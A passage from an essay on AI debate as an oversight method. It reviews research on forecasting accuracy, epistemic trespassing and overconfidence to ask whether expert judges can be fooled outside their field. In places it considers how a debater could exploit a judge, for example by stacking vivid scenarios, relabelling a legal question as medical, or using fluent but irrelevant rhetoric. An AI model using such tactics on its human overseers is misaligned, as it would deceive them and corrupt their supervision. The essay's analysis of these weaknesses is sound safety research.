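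The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in a 2007 post for Econlib, arguing that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", whose answers seem obvious to a specialist. He also offered a short list of plausible outcomes, which ruled out absurd predictions such as an economy growing by a million per cent. Both choices shrink the gap between someone who knows the subject and someone who is guessing.

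Caplan's objection matters a lot for debate, because the crux of a debate could easily be a "dumb question" in some field. The legal point that decided the glaucoma case, for example, is a dumb question to a malpractice lawyer. Tetlock seldom tested his experts on this kind of knowledge, so his results don't measure how much worse a judge does without it.

### Open minds and detailed stories

Speciality and experience made little difference to accuracy in Tetlock's study, but style of thinking mattered. He used the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and foxes, who know many things, distrust grand theories and piece together evidence that may conflict. Foxes were better at calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs, but still did worse than the statistical models.

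Foxes were also more willing to change their minds. Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a person should revise a belief after an event, given how likely the event was if the belief is true and how likely it was if the belief is false. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure of a theory. The theory gives some event a 20% chance, a rival theory gives it an 80% chance, and the event happens. Confidence in the theory should then fall to

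(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%.

When their forecasts failed, Tetlock's foxes moved on average 59% of the distance that the theorem required, and his hedgehogs moved 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up about 50% sure of the theory and a typical hedgehog about 64% sure. But when their forecasts came true, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%.

Debate depends on judges who give up a bias once someone exposes it, so a hedgehog who is an expert on the subject may be a worse judge than a fox who isn't.

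Open-mindedness also had a drawback. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, then divided the question into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum in Quebec, the economy and the level of ill feeling. The experts' probabilities added up to 1 for the basic question, as they should, but to 1.58 on average for the detailed scenarios, and to 2.09 among foxes. Each scenario made its own outcome seem more likely, and the forecasters did not lower the probabilities of the others enough. When Tetlock had them adjust their figures to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts became about as inaccurate as the hedgehogs'.

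LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario inflated experts' estimates of its probability more than dilettantes' estimates. Specialists can presumably imagine a story about their own subject more vividly. A debater could exploit this by describing in detail many ways its answer might be true, which an expert might find especially convincing. None of Tetlock's forecasters faced an adversary who chose the scenarios, but the result suggests that knowing a subject can make some kinds of persuasion more effective.

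### Generalists with a forecasting record

The US intelligence community later sponsored a tournament to find out how accurate forecasts could become. From 2011 to 2013, five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions about subjects such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, won. Each year it grouped the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

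Tetlock and colleagues report that those forecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the forecasters had mostly been lucky. They also report that the superforecasters' averaged forecasts in the second year beat the accuracy goals set for the fourth. Among the project's other forecasters, training in avoiding common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, and working in teams or prediction markets improved it by roughly the same amount.

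The superforecasters' success across many topics is evidence that some skill in weighing evidence is not specific to any field. This supports Irving and Askell's hope that the ability to judge a debate might transfer between fields even when knowledge does not. But the project identified superforecasters by checking thousands of forecasts against events, which is very different from recruiting judges for their eminence in a field. Their skill was also in forecasting rather than judging debates, and they practised it on many questions with known results.

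### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought generalists and specialists together to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament had four stages over four months, and participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate.

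By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own domain were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

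Specialists were clearly more accurate on the AI questions. The questions covered three tests of language models: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text. Forecasters also predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

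| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts may have been closer because they knew more about AI, or because people who work on a technology expect it to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

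The climate questions give some support to the second explanation, because the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both questions and less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

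Individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than they would have been by always predicting no change, or by always predicting that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving trends. It also found that a group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, a far larger difference than the one between specialists and generalists.

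Unusually, the tournament also tested whether argument could bring specialists and superforecasters closer together. The specialists were more pessimistic about long-run threats, above all AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion in which participants were rewarded for sharing their best arguments.

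Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinion when embarrassing feedback is far off. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were. The questions resolved so far don't show who was right to keep their opinion, because participants' accuracy on them was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk.

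Resisting persuasion helps a debate judge only if the judge still responds to good arguments. A judge who never changes their mind is safe from rhetoric but can't learn from the opponent who exposes it. But the tournament's participants differed from judges in that they had their own forecasts to defend, while a judge can begin a debate without a position. They were also rewarded for making others more accurate, whereas debaters are rewarded for winning.

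### Predicting experiments and social trends

Political forecasts depend on events that nobody controls. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017) tested experts on a narrower task, forecasting the results of an experiment that had already taken place. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. The researchers varied one paragraph of the instructions to offer different rewards or other kinds of motivation, such as a comparison with other workers. They gave forecasters the results of three versions and asked them to predict how hard people had worked in the other 15, whose results nobody had seen.

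The 208 academics who completed the forecasts were behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But DellaVigna and Pope could not identify the better forecasters from their credentials. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics were no more accurate if they had more citations, had worked on the kind of motivation in question, belonged to a particular subfield or knew the online platform. The academics had wrongly expected highly cited researchers to do better.

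DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from undergraduates, MBA students and online workers. These non-experts' forecasts were further from the true scores than the academics' were, mainly because the non-experts misjudged how hard people would work overall. But they ranked the 15 versions as accurately as the academics did. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the real order, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

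This is encouraging for lay judges, because choosing between two debaters is closer to ranking than to estimating a number. But everyone has some experience of what makes people work harder, and an untrained person has far less to go on when comparing two readings of a medical scan. *Can large language models help predict results* describes another behavioural study in which researchers forecast the results more accurately than a sample recruited at the University of Auckland on both measures. The researchers' median squared error was 0.09, against 0.28 for the university sample, and their forecasts' average correlation with the results was 0.61, against 0.38.

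Social scientists had less success predicting how society would change during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a tournament in which 86 teams received more than three years of US data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and several kinds of racial and gender bias, and forecast each one month by month for the next year. The same data went to 802 members of the public.

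Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four of the 12 measures, but the evidence of a difference was strong only for life satisfaction. They beat all three of the project's simple statistical methods on only one measure. In a second round, after six more months of data, 120 teams beat those methods on five measures.

Teams could choose measures on which none of their members had published, so the Forecasting Collaborative could also compare scientists inside and outside their own research area. Teams with a member who had published on the subject were more accurate, an advantage that did not appear in Tetlock's results, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Experience of earlier forecasting tournaments explained about 1%, and teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to accuracy.

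Method seems to have mattered more. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first round their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. Teams that used past data in their forecasts beat the public. Knowing a field's theories apparently helped little with prediction without disciplined analysis of the data, which a careful person from another field could also do.

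### From forecasts to debates

Most questions in these tournaments had no answer yet when people made their forecasts. A debate will often concern a question that already has one, such as whether a proof contains an error or whether a doctor's conduct met the legal standard. The Forecasting Collaborative warns against equating the two tasks. People judging a past event usually know a lot about what else was happening at the time, so the task tests their explanations more than their ability to predict.

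Uncertainty about the future also limits how much an expert can outscore a layperson. Suppose the best available evidence gives an event a 70% chance. An expert who knows this and says 70% can expect a Brier score of 0.21, while a layperson who says 50% will score 0.25. If the answer is already fixed and the expert knows it, the expert scores 0 and the layperson scores 0.25. An expert's advantage can therefore look small in a tournament even if the same knowledge would be decisive in a debate about a question that already has an answer.

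Specialists may therefore have a much larger advantage in debates within their field than they had in Tetlock's study. If so, they would also lose more when a debate moves outside their field, as chess masters do when the pieces are in random positions. The small differences in forecasting tournaments can't rule this out. The tournament results apply most directly to debates that depend on a prediction, such as whether a new policy will reduce crime, where even the right specialist may add little.

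Unlike a forecaster studying election results or oil prices, a debate judge also faces an adversary who selects the evidence and hears from an opposing debater who can point out missing facts.

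## Epistemic trespassing and whether experts notice it

Experts who are less accurate outside their field could still be safe judges if they noticed when a debate had left it. The argument against relying on a single expert therefore also depends on experts often failing to notice. Ballantyne's theory of epistemic trespassing describes how experts judge questions outside their field and what they should do if they notice they are doing so. Psychologists have separately studied how well people know the limits of their own knowledge.

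### What counts as trespassing

Ballantyne uses the term "trespassers" for experts who pass judgment outside their competence. His best-known example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers ran studies and did not find these effects, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin manufacturers paid for his public vitamin C campaign and made fortunes from it.

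Most people can see that a chemist who prescribes cancer treatments is outside his field. Ballantyne thinks less obvious cases are much more common, because so many questions are hybridized, meaning that they draw on several fields. A question can also become hybridized over time. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied free will mainly by analysing concepts and looking for counterexamples. Neuroscientists then reported unconscious precursors of apparently free choices, and other researchers began testing what influences people's reactions to the philosophers' thought experiments. A philosopher who kept answering "Are we free?" in the old way could become a trespasser while still working on the same question.

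Someone who crosses into another field may lack its evidence, its skills or both. In the glaucoma case, a medical statistician who has never read the studies of eye pressure has the skill to evaluate them but lacks the evidence. An ophthalmologist who has read every relevant court ruling, but doesn't know how courts weigh one precedent against another, lacks the skill. An ophthalmologist who also hasn't read the rulings lacks both.

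A debate can help the statistician more than either ophthalmologist. Debaters supply evidence, so the statistician may learn the missing evidence during the debate, provided the two sides together raise everything important. Debaters can't teach a judge to read case law in a few short statements, although an opponent can point out a particular misreading.

### Why noticing should lower confidence

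Ballantyne objects to experts confidently answering another field's questions, but not to their investigating them. Confident answers break a principle he states: if an expert in one field accepts a claim *p*, and recognises that they lack another field's evidence about *p* or the skills to evaluate it, they have a reason to lower their confidence in *p*, unless they have reason to accept a defence. A defence is a fact showing that they broke no rule of good judgment in accepting *p*.

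This reason concerns how the expert arrived at the belief and has no direct bearing on whether *p* is true. Philosophers call it higher-order evidence. Ballantyne compares the expert to a mechanic who knows two reliable tests for an engine fault, one taking five minutes and the other several hours. After a clear result on the quick test, the mechanic can sensibly skip the slow one. Experts could likewise ignore another field's evidence if their own field's methods were good enough to settle the question. But an expert who knows that a question is hybridized has grounds to doubt that those methods are good enough.

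Ballantyne leaves open how far confidence should fall. As an illustration, suppose the ophthalmologist is 90% sure that the doctor in the glaucoma case was not negligent, because the doctor followed ordinary practice. The ophthalmologist then realises that ordinary practice may not satisfy the law. They put the chance of that at 40%, and if it is so, they have no idea which side is right. Their confidence should drop to

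0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

If the judge's stated probability sets the reward, the debater defending the doctor now gets 0.74 instead of 0.90, so an argument that exploits the judge's ignorance of law is rewarded less. But the same debater wins either way if the judge can only name a winner. A modest judge therefore protects a debate only if the protocol lets them express their doubt.

Ballantyne recommends that trespassers either learn the other field or confine their confident answers to questions that belong to their own. The philosopher Al Mele took the harder course and learned enough science to work out what it implied for free will. An expert can also give a conditional answer, such as "if the law requires only ordinary practice, the doctor was not negligent." An ophthalmologist could give that answer honestly and a lawyer would find it useful, but a debate judge who must pick one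 winner cannot answer conditionally.

Experts can't always avoid trespassing by narrowing their question, either. Ballantyne points out that even the question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, which looks purely metaphysical, involves the laws of nature, which philosophers of science study, and experimental findings about people's intuitions.

### Three defences

Experts who notice that they are judging a question outside their field might still have a good excuse, such as that the other field contains nothing relevant. Ballantyne dismisses astrology on these grounds, though astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks. But people dismiss fields too easily. Many philosophers from distant subfields have told Ballantyne that a famous problem in his own is a complete waste of time.

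Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes a survey from Dunning's laboratory that suggests one source of such contempt. People who distrusted scientists on subjects such as vaccines and climate change mostly did not know the basics of how scientific method restricts what scientists can conclude, and thought that scientists could say whatever they liked. An ophthalmologist with a similar view of lawyers might decide that the law adds nothing to medical opinion, which would be the wrong conclusion in the glaucoma case.

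Another excuse is that evidence from the expert's own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that if one field had conclusive evidence, specialists in the others would presumably have stopped arguing. This reply is weaker for AI debates, because a debater assigned a false answer will defend it even when the question is settled. If that answer contradicts basic optics, the ophthalmologist can reject it without understanding anything else in the transcript. A capable debater would try to rely on claims that the judge can't refute so directly.

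Ballantyne expects most trespassers to rely on the excuse that their skills transfer. Richard Dawkins, a biologist who writes about religion, has said that he doesn't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Ballantyne objects that trespassers have no record of good judgments in the new field, so they can't tell whether their skills have transferred. He compares them to a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied jazz. Nobody should believe the pianist before hearing a performance. He also objects that trespassers lack the background knowledge needed to apply much general advice. Even if their skills transfer, they still need the other field's evidence.

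Transfer experiments support part of this, since general habits such as checking sources carry over better than knowledge of what goes wrong in practice. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this is not enough to justify trespassing. Trespassers also need a good sense of whom to defer to, which means taking seriously what people in the field think and how their disagreements are structured. A debate with one speaker on each side shows this poorly, because a fringe opinion gets as much space as the consensus.

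### Who draws the boundary

Ballantyne treats every move into another field as suspect until the expert can defend it, which seems too strict where fields overlap. For example, an oncologist may recommend a bone marrow transplant, and the patient's haematologist may reject the advice because the patient absorbs too little nutrition to qualify for one. The haematologist knows less about cancer but more about this patient's overall health. A hospital lawyer can speak with authority about the criteria for brain death, because lawyers help draft the policies that contain them, but not about how to set a ventilator.

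On this more permissive view, competence comes in degrees, and experts are justified in judging a claim outside their field to the extent that the two fields overlap on that claim. This view is more useful for choosing judges than a general warning against trespassing, since the lawyer would be a reasonable judge of one medical claim and a poor judge of the next. It also makes the limits of an expert's competence harder to notice, because they may fall between two sentences of the same argument.

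Noah Smith, who writes about economics, doubts that anyone can draw the boundary impartially. In his Noahpinion essay *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he observes that experts mostly get their standing from one another. Ballantyne presents Dawkins as a trespasser partly because philosophers of religion say that he ignores the real issues. But Dawkins has made religion his main subject for at least a decade, and clergy or sociologists could claim the subject as easily as philosophers. Smith calls it "epistemic squatting" when a group controls a subject without the expertise it claims. He accuses string theorists and one school of macroeconomists of this, and says that scholars in neighbouring fields have done most of the work of exposing them.

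Smith's question matters in practice in a debate because whoever chooses the judge has to decide which field the crux belongs to. The answer also matters to the debaters, since one that does well with ophthalmologists as judges has an incentive to present a legal question as a medical one.

Smith adds that trespassing has benefits that Ballantyne neglects. In one study, roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to overcome people's reluctance to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' fields than for its own. The crowdsourcing company InnoCentive posted 21 problems that a drug company's chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders, including a lawyer who worked on chemical patents, solved just over a third of them.

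In these cases, outsiders proposed solutions that people who knew the field could then check. In a debate, the AI systems propose answers and the outsider, as judge, checks them. A fresh perspective is much less valuable in that role, because there may be nobody who can catch the judge's mistakes.

### What is wrong with it, and whose fault it is

Ballantyne's principle applies only to experts who recognise that they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently never did. The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, argues that an account of the wrong should also cover people like Pauling and explain why their expertise matters. He locates the wrong in the relationship between experts and their audience. In his view, trespassers abuse their authority as experts and neglect the vulnerability of novices, who can't easily tell when an expert is speaking outside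 their field.

There may be no novices listening when a debate judge gives a verdict, but people who later use a system trained on the judge's verdicts are at risk, especially if its developer assures them that experts supervised it. The judge can put them at risk without claiming any special authority. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who strays into another field is still trespassing even after telling the court that they are not speaking as an expert. By the same reasoning, a note in the training data saying that the judge was unsure of the law would not make a bad verdict harmless.

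Pauling chose to write about vitamins, but a debate judge is assigned a question they can't settle alone. Philosophers have criticised that kind of task in other settings. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* calls adjudicating disputes between experts the "least palatable response", even for people with expertise in something else. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* likewise argues that outsiders who try to work out which of two experts to trust commit a fault closely related to trespassing. If these criticisms are right, choosing a more careful judge won't be enough, because the problem is the task itself.

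In medicine, an institution may have made trespassing part of the job. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, an article about a Canadian trial of breast cancer screening, criticises the national task force that writes guidelines for family doctors and nurses. Kidney specialists chaired its breast screening panel in 2011 and 2018. The teams included no breast surgeon, radiologist, pathologist or oncologist, and specialists in the subject contributed mainly by filling in an emailed form.

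The critics write partly on behalf of radiologists, whose field the panel left out, so they are not neutral about which experts should answer the question. A defender of the panel could say that its job was to evaluate trials, which a kidney specialist may do well, and that people who screen for a living have a stake in the result. This is Smith's problem again, since each side describes the question so that its own people are the experts.

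Debate is better defended against trespassing than the panel is, because it is supposed to narrow the question before the judge decides. If every debate ended on a claim as easy to check as whether one number is prime, judges would only rule on matters within their competence, however many fields the original question involved. An ophthalmologist would be trespassing if the debate ended on the legal standard of care, but not if it ended on the meaning of a pressure reading.

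### Why a capable person might miss the boundary

In a later paper, *I'm, like, a very smart person*, DiPaolo (2021) proposes self-licensing as an explanation for why otherwise careful thinkers trespass. People self-license when they do something questionable because they believe their credentials make it acceptable. Credentials sometimes do make a behaviour acceptable. For example, a parent may film their small child in the bath when a stranger may not. The reasoning goes wrong if the person lacks the credential or if the credential doesn't justify the behaviour.

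DiPaolo applies this to Scott Atlas, a radiologist who advised the US coronavirus task force in 2020 without expertise in epidemiology. Atlas may have thought his medical degree made him an expert on epidemics, in which case he was mistaken about his credentials. Or he may have known it did not, but thought being a doctor entitled him to pronounce on epidemics anyway. DiPaolo admits that outsiders cannot tell which is true, and presents self-licensing as a hypothesis that needs investigation.

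If the hypothesis is right, inviting someone to judge because of their expertise could make them less alert, since the invitation reminds them of a real achievement just when they need to ask whether it is relevant. Telling experts to reflect on their qualifications might not help either, because a trespasser of this kind has already done so and felt reassured.

Ballantyne explains the same blindness with a finding by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning. In their 1999 article *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, they tested people on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how well they had done. Those in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to recognise a good answer as to give one, so those who lack it can't tell that their own answers are poor.

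*Dunning Kruger Effect*, a review of the later research, cites a survey in which about 1,500 American adults chose between testing a drug on 1,000 people and testing it on 500 while another 500 took a placebo. Only 38% chose the placebo design for the right reason. Someone who doesn't know what a comparison group is for won't notice that a study lacks one, and so gets no warning that a debate has moved beyond their competence.

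Critics object that statistics alone could produce much of Kruger and Dunning's pattern. Suppose everyone, skilled or not, estimates their own percentile by the same rule:

estimate = 55 + 0.2 × actual percentile.

A person at the 12th percentile will guess about the 57th, which is 45 points too high, and a person at the 88th will guess about the 73rd, which is 15 points too low. The low scorer looks deluded and the high scorer modest, although both estimate in the same way. This pattern appears whenever estimates rise more slowly than scores.

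People's estimates of their own scores may rise only slowly with their actual scores for mundane reasons. Some people score low through bad luck but base their estimates on their usual ability. Many people also consider themselves above average, which raises estimates among low and high scorers alike. Multiple-choice tests add another distortion, because people who know little guess more often. When they correctly say they don't know an answer and then guess it right, their self-assessment looks wrong.

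This criticism mainly concerns why low scorers overrate themselves. It doesn't settle how well people can judge their own ability, which is what matters for a debate. Self-ratings may rise only slightly with test scores because the tests were noisy, in which case people may know their limits better than the figures suggest. But if the slope is really that shallow, a judge's assurance that they understand the subject is very weak evidence that they do.

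Kruger and Dunning measured ordinary skills, and their participants were not experts working outside their field. Their results apply to such experts only if those experts resemble other low scorers. Experts could overestimate themselves less than other low scorers, because they know from experience how much there is to learn in a field, or more, because they are used to being right.

### Claiming to know things that do not exist

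Asking people about invented concepts is a cleaner test, since nobody can know anything about them. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) reports that people who rated their own knowledge of finance highly were more likely to claim to know made-up financial concepts, regardless of how much they really knew about finance.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes an experiment in which 100 people rated their familiarity with 15 financial terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity", and three were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". In another experiment, the researchers warned 49 people that some items on a list would be fictitious. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable were still more likely to claim familiarity with made-up terms such as "meta-toxins".

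A further experiment showed that feeling knowledgeable made people more likely to make such claims. The researchers gave some people an easy quiz about well-known American cities, others a hard quiz about obscure places, and the rest no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz afterwards thought they knew more about geography, and they were more likely than the others to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

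The British Psychological Society summed up the research by warning that experts can find it difficult to recognise when they are out of their depth. That goes further than the experiments, which measured how expert people felt rather than how expert they were. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning also found that the effect was specific to the subject people felt they knew. Those who felt knowledgeable about biology, for example, claimed to know invented biology terms.

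These results therefore show overconfidence within what people consider their own field. They don't suggest that an ophthalmologist's confidence about eyes would lead them to accept an invented legal doctrine. If anything, they suggest that a debater would do better to invent an eye condition. The danger increases if people define their field too broadly. A doctor who feels expert in "medicine" might claim to recognise made-up terms from any branch of it, including branches they have never practised.

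Real knowledge gives some protection against overclaiming. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, found that true experts were less likely to claim false knowledge, especially among people who thought highly of their own expertise. A journal newsletter (OBHDP, 2024) reports that this conclusion came from combining 17 studies and calls the protection modest. The protection applies only within the expert's field, so a judge working outside that field would lose it and might still feel confident.

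A little teaching could make matters worse. *Learning More Than You Can Know* reports that introductory education leads people to overestimate how much they know. A short course on negligence law would be an obvious way to prepare an ophthalmologist to judge the glaucoma debate, but this result suggests measuring the course's effect on the judge's confidence as well as their knowledge.

### Experts who are wrong in their own field

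Accomplished specialists also misjudge the limits of their knowledge in their own fields. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, gave questions to experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and asked how confident they were in each answer. The experts were less overconfident overall than the non-experts and more confident in their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong.

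These results are compatible because the experts got more answers right, as the John Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game* explains. Suppose an expert answers 80% of questions correctly, and is on average 90% sure of the correct answers and 75% sure of the wrong ones. Their average confidence is 87%, which is 7 points above their accuracy. If a non-expert answers half the questions correctly, and is on average 70% sure when right and 65% sure when wrong, their average confidence is 67.5%, which is 17.5 points above their accuracy. The expert is better calibrated overall, even though they are more confident in their wrong answers than the non-expert is.

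A designer who checks only average overconfidence would prefer the expert, and would usually be right. But a trained debater looks for the judge's mistakes, and this expert is more confident than a non-expert when mistaken. Han and Dunning also found that experts' confidence, like non-experts', tended to be a poor guide to which of their answers were right. A debate that relied on experts to report when they were unsure would therefore miss many of their errors.

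All of this happened inside the experts' own fields, so it supports the premise only indirectly. People who don't recognise their errors in a familiar field seem unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar one, but experts might be more cautious there because it feels unfamiliar.

### Earned dogmatism

A judge who feels expert may also listen less. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that people who feel like experts become more closed-minded because society allows experts to be somewhat dogmatic, and they reported support for this in six experiments. In one experiment, described in Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, 50 people recruited online took either an easy or a hard test of general knowledge. Ottati said in a radio interview (WVAS, 2015) that success on such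 tests made people feel like experts for a while, and that they then responded more closed-mindedly than people who had just failed.

Direct replications published in 2018 found the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel expert. Real expertise is a separate question, and *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (Ottati, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence on whether politically knowledgeable people are more or less open-minded as mixed.

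The quiz experiment suggests that the feeling of expertise might carry over to other fields more easily than expertise does. That would be a serious problem for debate, because it would make judges slower to change their minds. But the experiment doesn't show that experts are overconfident, either inside or outside their field, because passing an easy quiz doesn't make someone an expert. The replications also make the effect too uncertain to count on. Researchers could easily test it by telling some judges that they were chosen as experts and telling others nothing.

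### Whether someone else can notice

None of these experiments gave accomplished experts questions from another field and recorded whether they noticed the change. The closest observation is encouraging, because Wineburg's historian who read Lincoln outside his own specialty knew that the material was unfamiliar and read more carefully as a result.

He was only one person, though, and nobody was trying to persuade him. He noticed the gap in his knowledge because the documents confused him. In a debate, one side can offer an explanation so clear that the judge never feels confused. An ophthalmologist who hears that doctors owe patients the care a competent colleague would give is unlikely to suspect a gap in their own knowledge, because the statement sounds like something they already believe.

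Other people can help a debate judge notice when a question falls outside the judge's expertise. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges, lawyers and jurors can often tell from a witness's credentials and track record that the witness is trespassing. Whoever runs a debate could check for this too, by comparing the debate judge's background with the claim that decided the verdict.

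The opposing debater can warn the ophthalmologist even earlier that the argument now depends on law. The other side will reply that it is medical common sense. Psychologists who study self-assessment distinguish monitoring one's knowledge from acting on the result, as a physician does by referring a patient to someone else. The warning can help with the monitoring, but the ophthalmologist still has to decide which debater is right about where medicine ends, and that may take some knowledge of the law. An ophthalmologist who gets this right can still act on it only if the rules allow a judge to refer the question to a lawyer.

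## Whether knowledge of one field protects against rhetoric in another

The third premise of the argument against relying on a single expert is that resistance to rhetoric depends on knowledge of the field under discussion. If an ophthalmologist could instead see through weak arguments on any subject, they could still reach a sound verdict without noticing that a debate had moved into law. Researchers have tested the premise by adding impressive but irrelevant material to a piece of reasoning and comparing how much it sways people with different training.

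### How judges fall back on surface cues

In the 1980s the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people respond mainly to an argument's content when they are willing and able to examine it. When they lack the motivation or knowledge to do so, they rely on easier cues, such as how confident the speaker sounds or how many points the speaker makes.

A conscientious debate judge is motivated to assess arguments carefully, so leaving their field should mainly affect their ability to do so. Suppose a debater in the glaucoma case says that the disease always causes obvious early symptoms. The ophthalmologist knows this is false, however well the debater puts it. But if the debater then says that courts treat a profession's ordinary practice as conclusive proof of due care, the ophthalmologist has no legal knowledge to check the claim against. They can tell that the sentence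 is clear, sounds legal and fits what they already believe, and perhaps that the other side's reply was shorter or more hesitant.

Several such cues affect how people rate scientific explanations. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes or add an empty label, as in "the patient sleeps badly because of insomnia". Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, asked 322 people to judge explanations of psychological findings. Length and irrelevant neuroscience independently made explanations more satisfying.

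Relying on cues such as fluency is often reasonable, because people who know a subject usually talk about it more fluently than people who don't. In a debate, however, the same model may argue both sides about equally fluently. Training also rewards whatever sways the judge, so a cue loses its value once the debaters learn to produce it. Among Liu and colleagues' 369 participants, rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side. If the premise is right, it would have moved experts in unrelated fields just as far.

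### Irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments on this subject are in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. They took 18 psychological findings and wrote four explanations of each. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. The other two repeated these explanations but added that brain scans linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain why people make the mistake.

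Eighty-one novices rated their satisfaction with the explanations from −3 to 3. Good explanations averaged about 0.9 with or without the neuroscience sentence. Bad ones averaged −0.73 without it and 0.16 with it, so adding it more than halved the gap between good and bad. The sentence raised ratings mainly for bad explanations, which is the effect a debater defending a false answer would want.

Irrelevant neuroscience also impressed 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and it still impressed them after a semester of teaching. Forty-eight neuroscience experts were not impressed, and they even gave good explanations lower ratings when these contained the irrelevant sentence.

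The study by Weisberg and colleagues is only indirect evidence for the premise. They tested the three groups in separate experiments, and neuroscientists differ from novices in age, education and research experience as well as in knowledge of the brain. Any of these differences could have protected them. A group of physicists or historians would have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not include one.

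In a 2015 paper, Weisberg and two colleagues showed 255 people a good and a bad explanation side by side, which is closer to a debate judge's situation. People generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience, so seeing both together was not enough to protect them.

### From school leavers to professors

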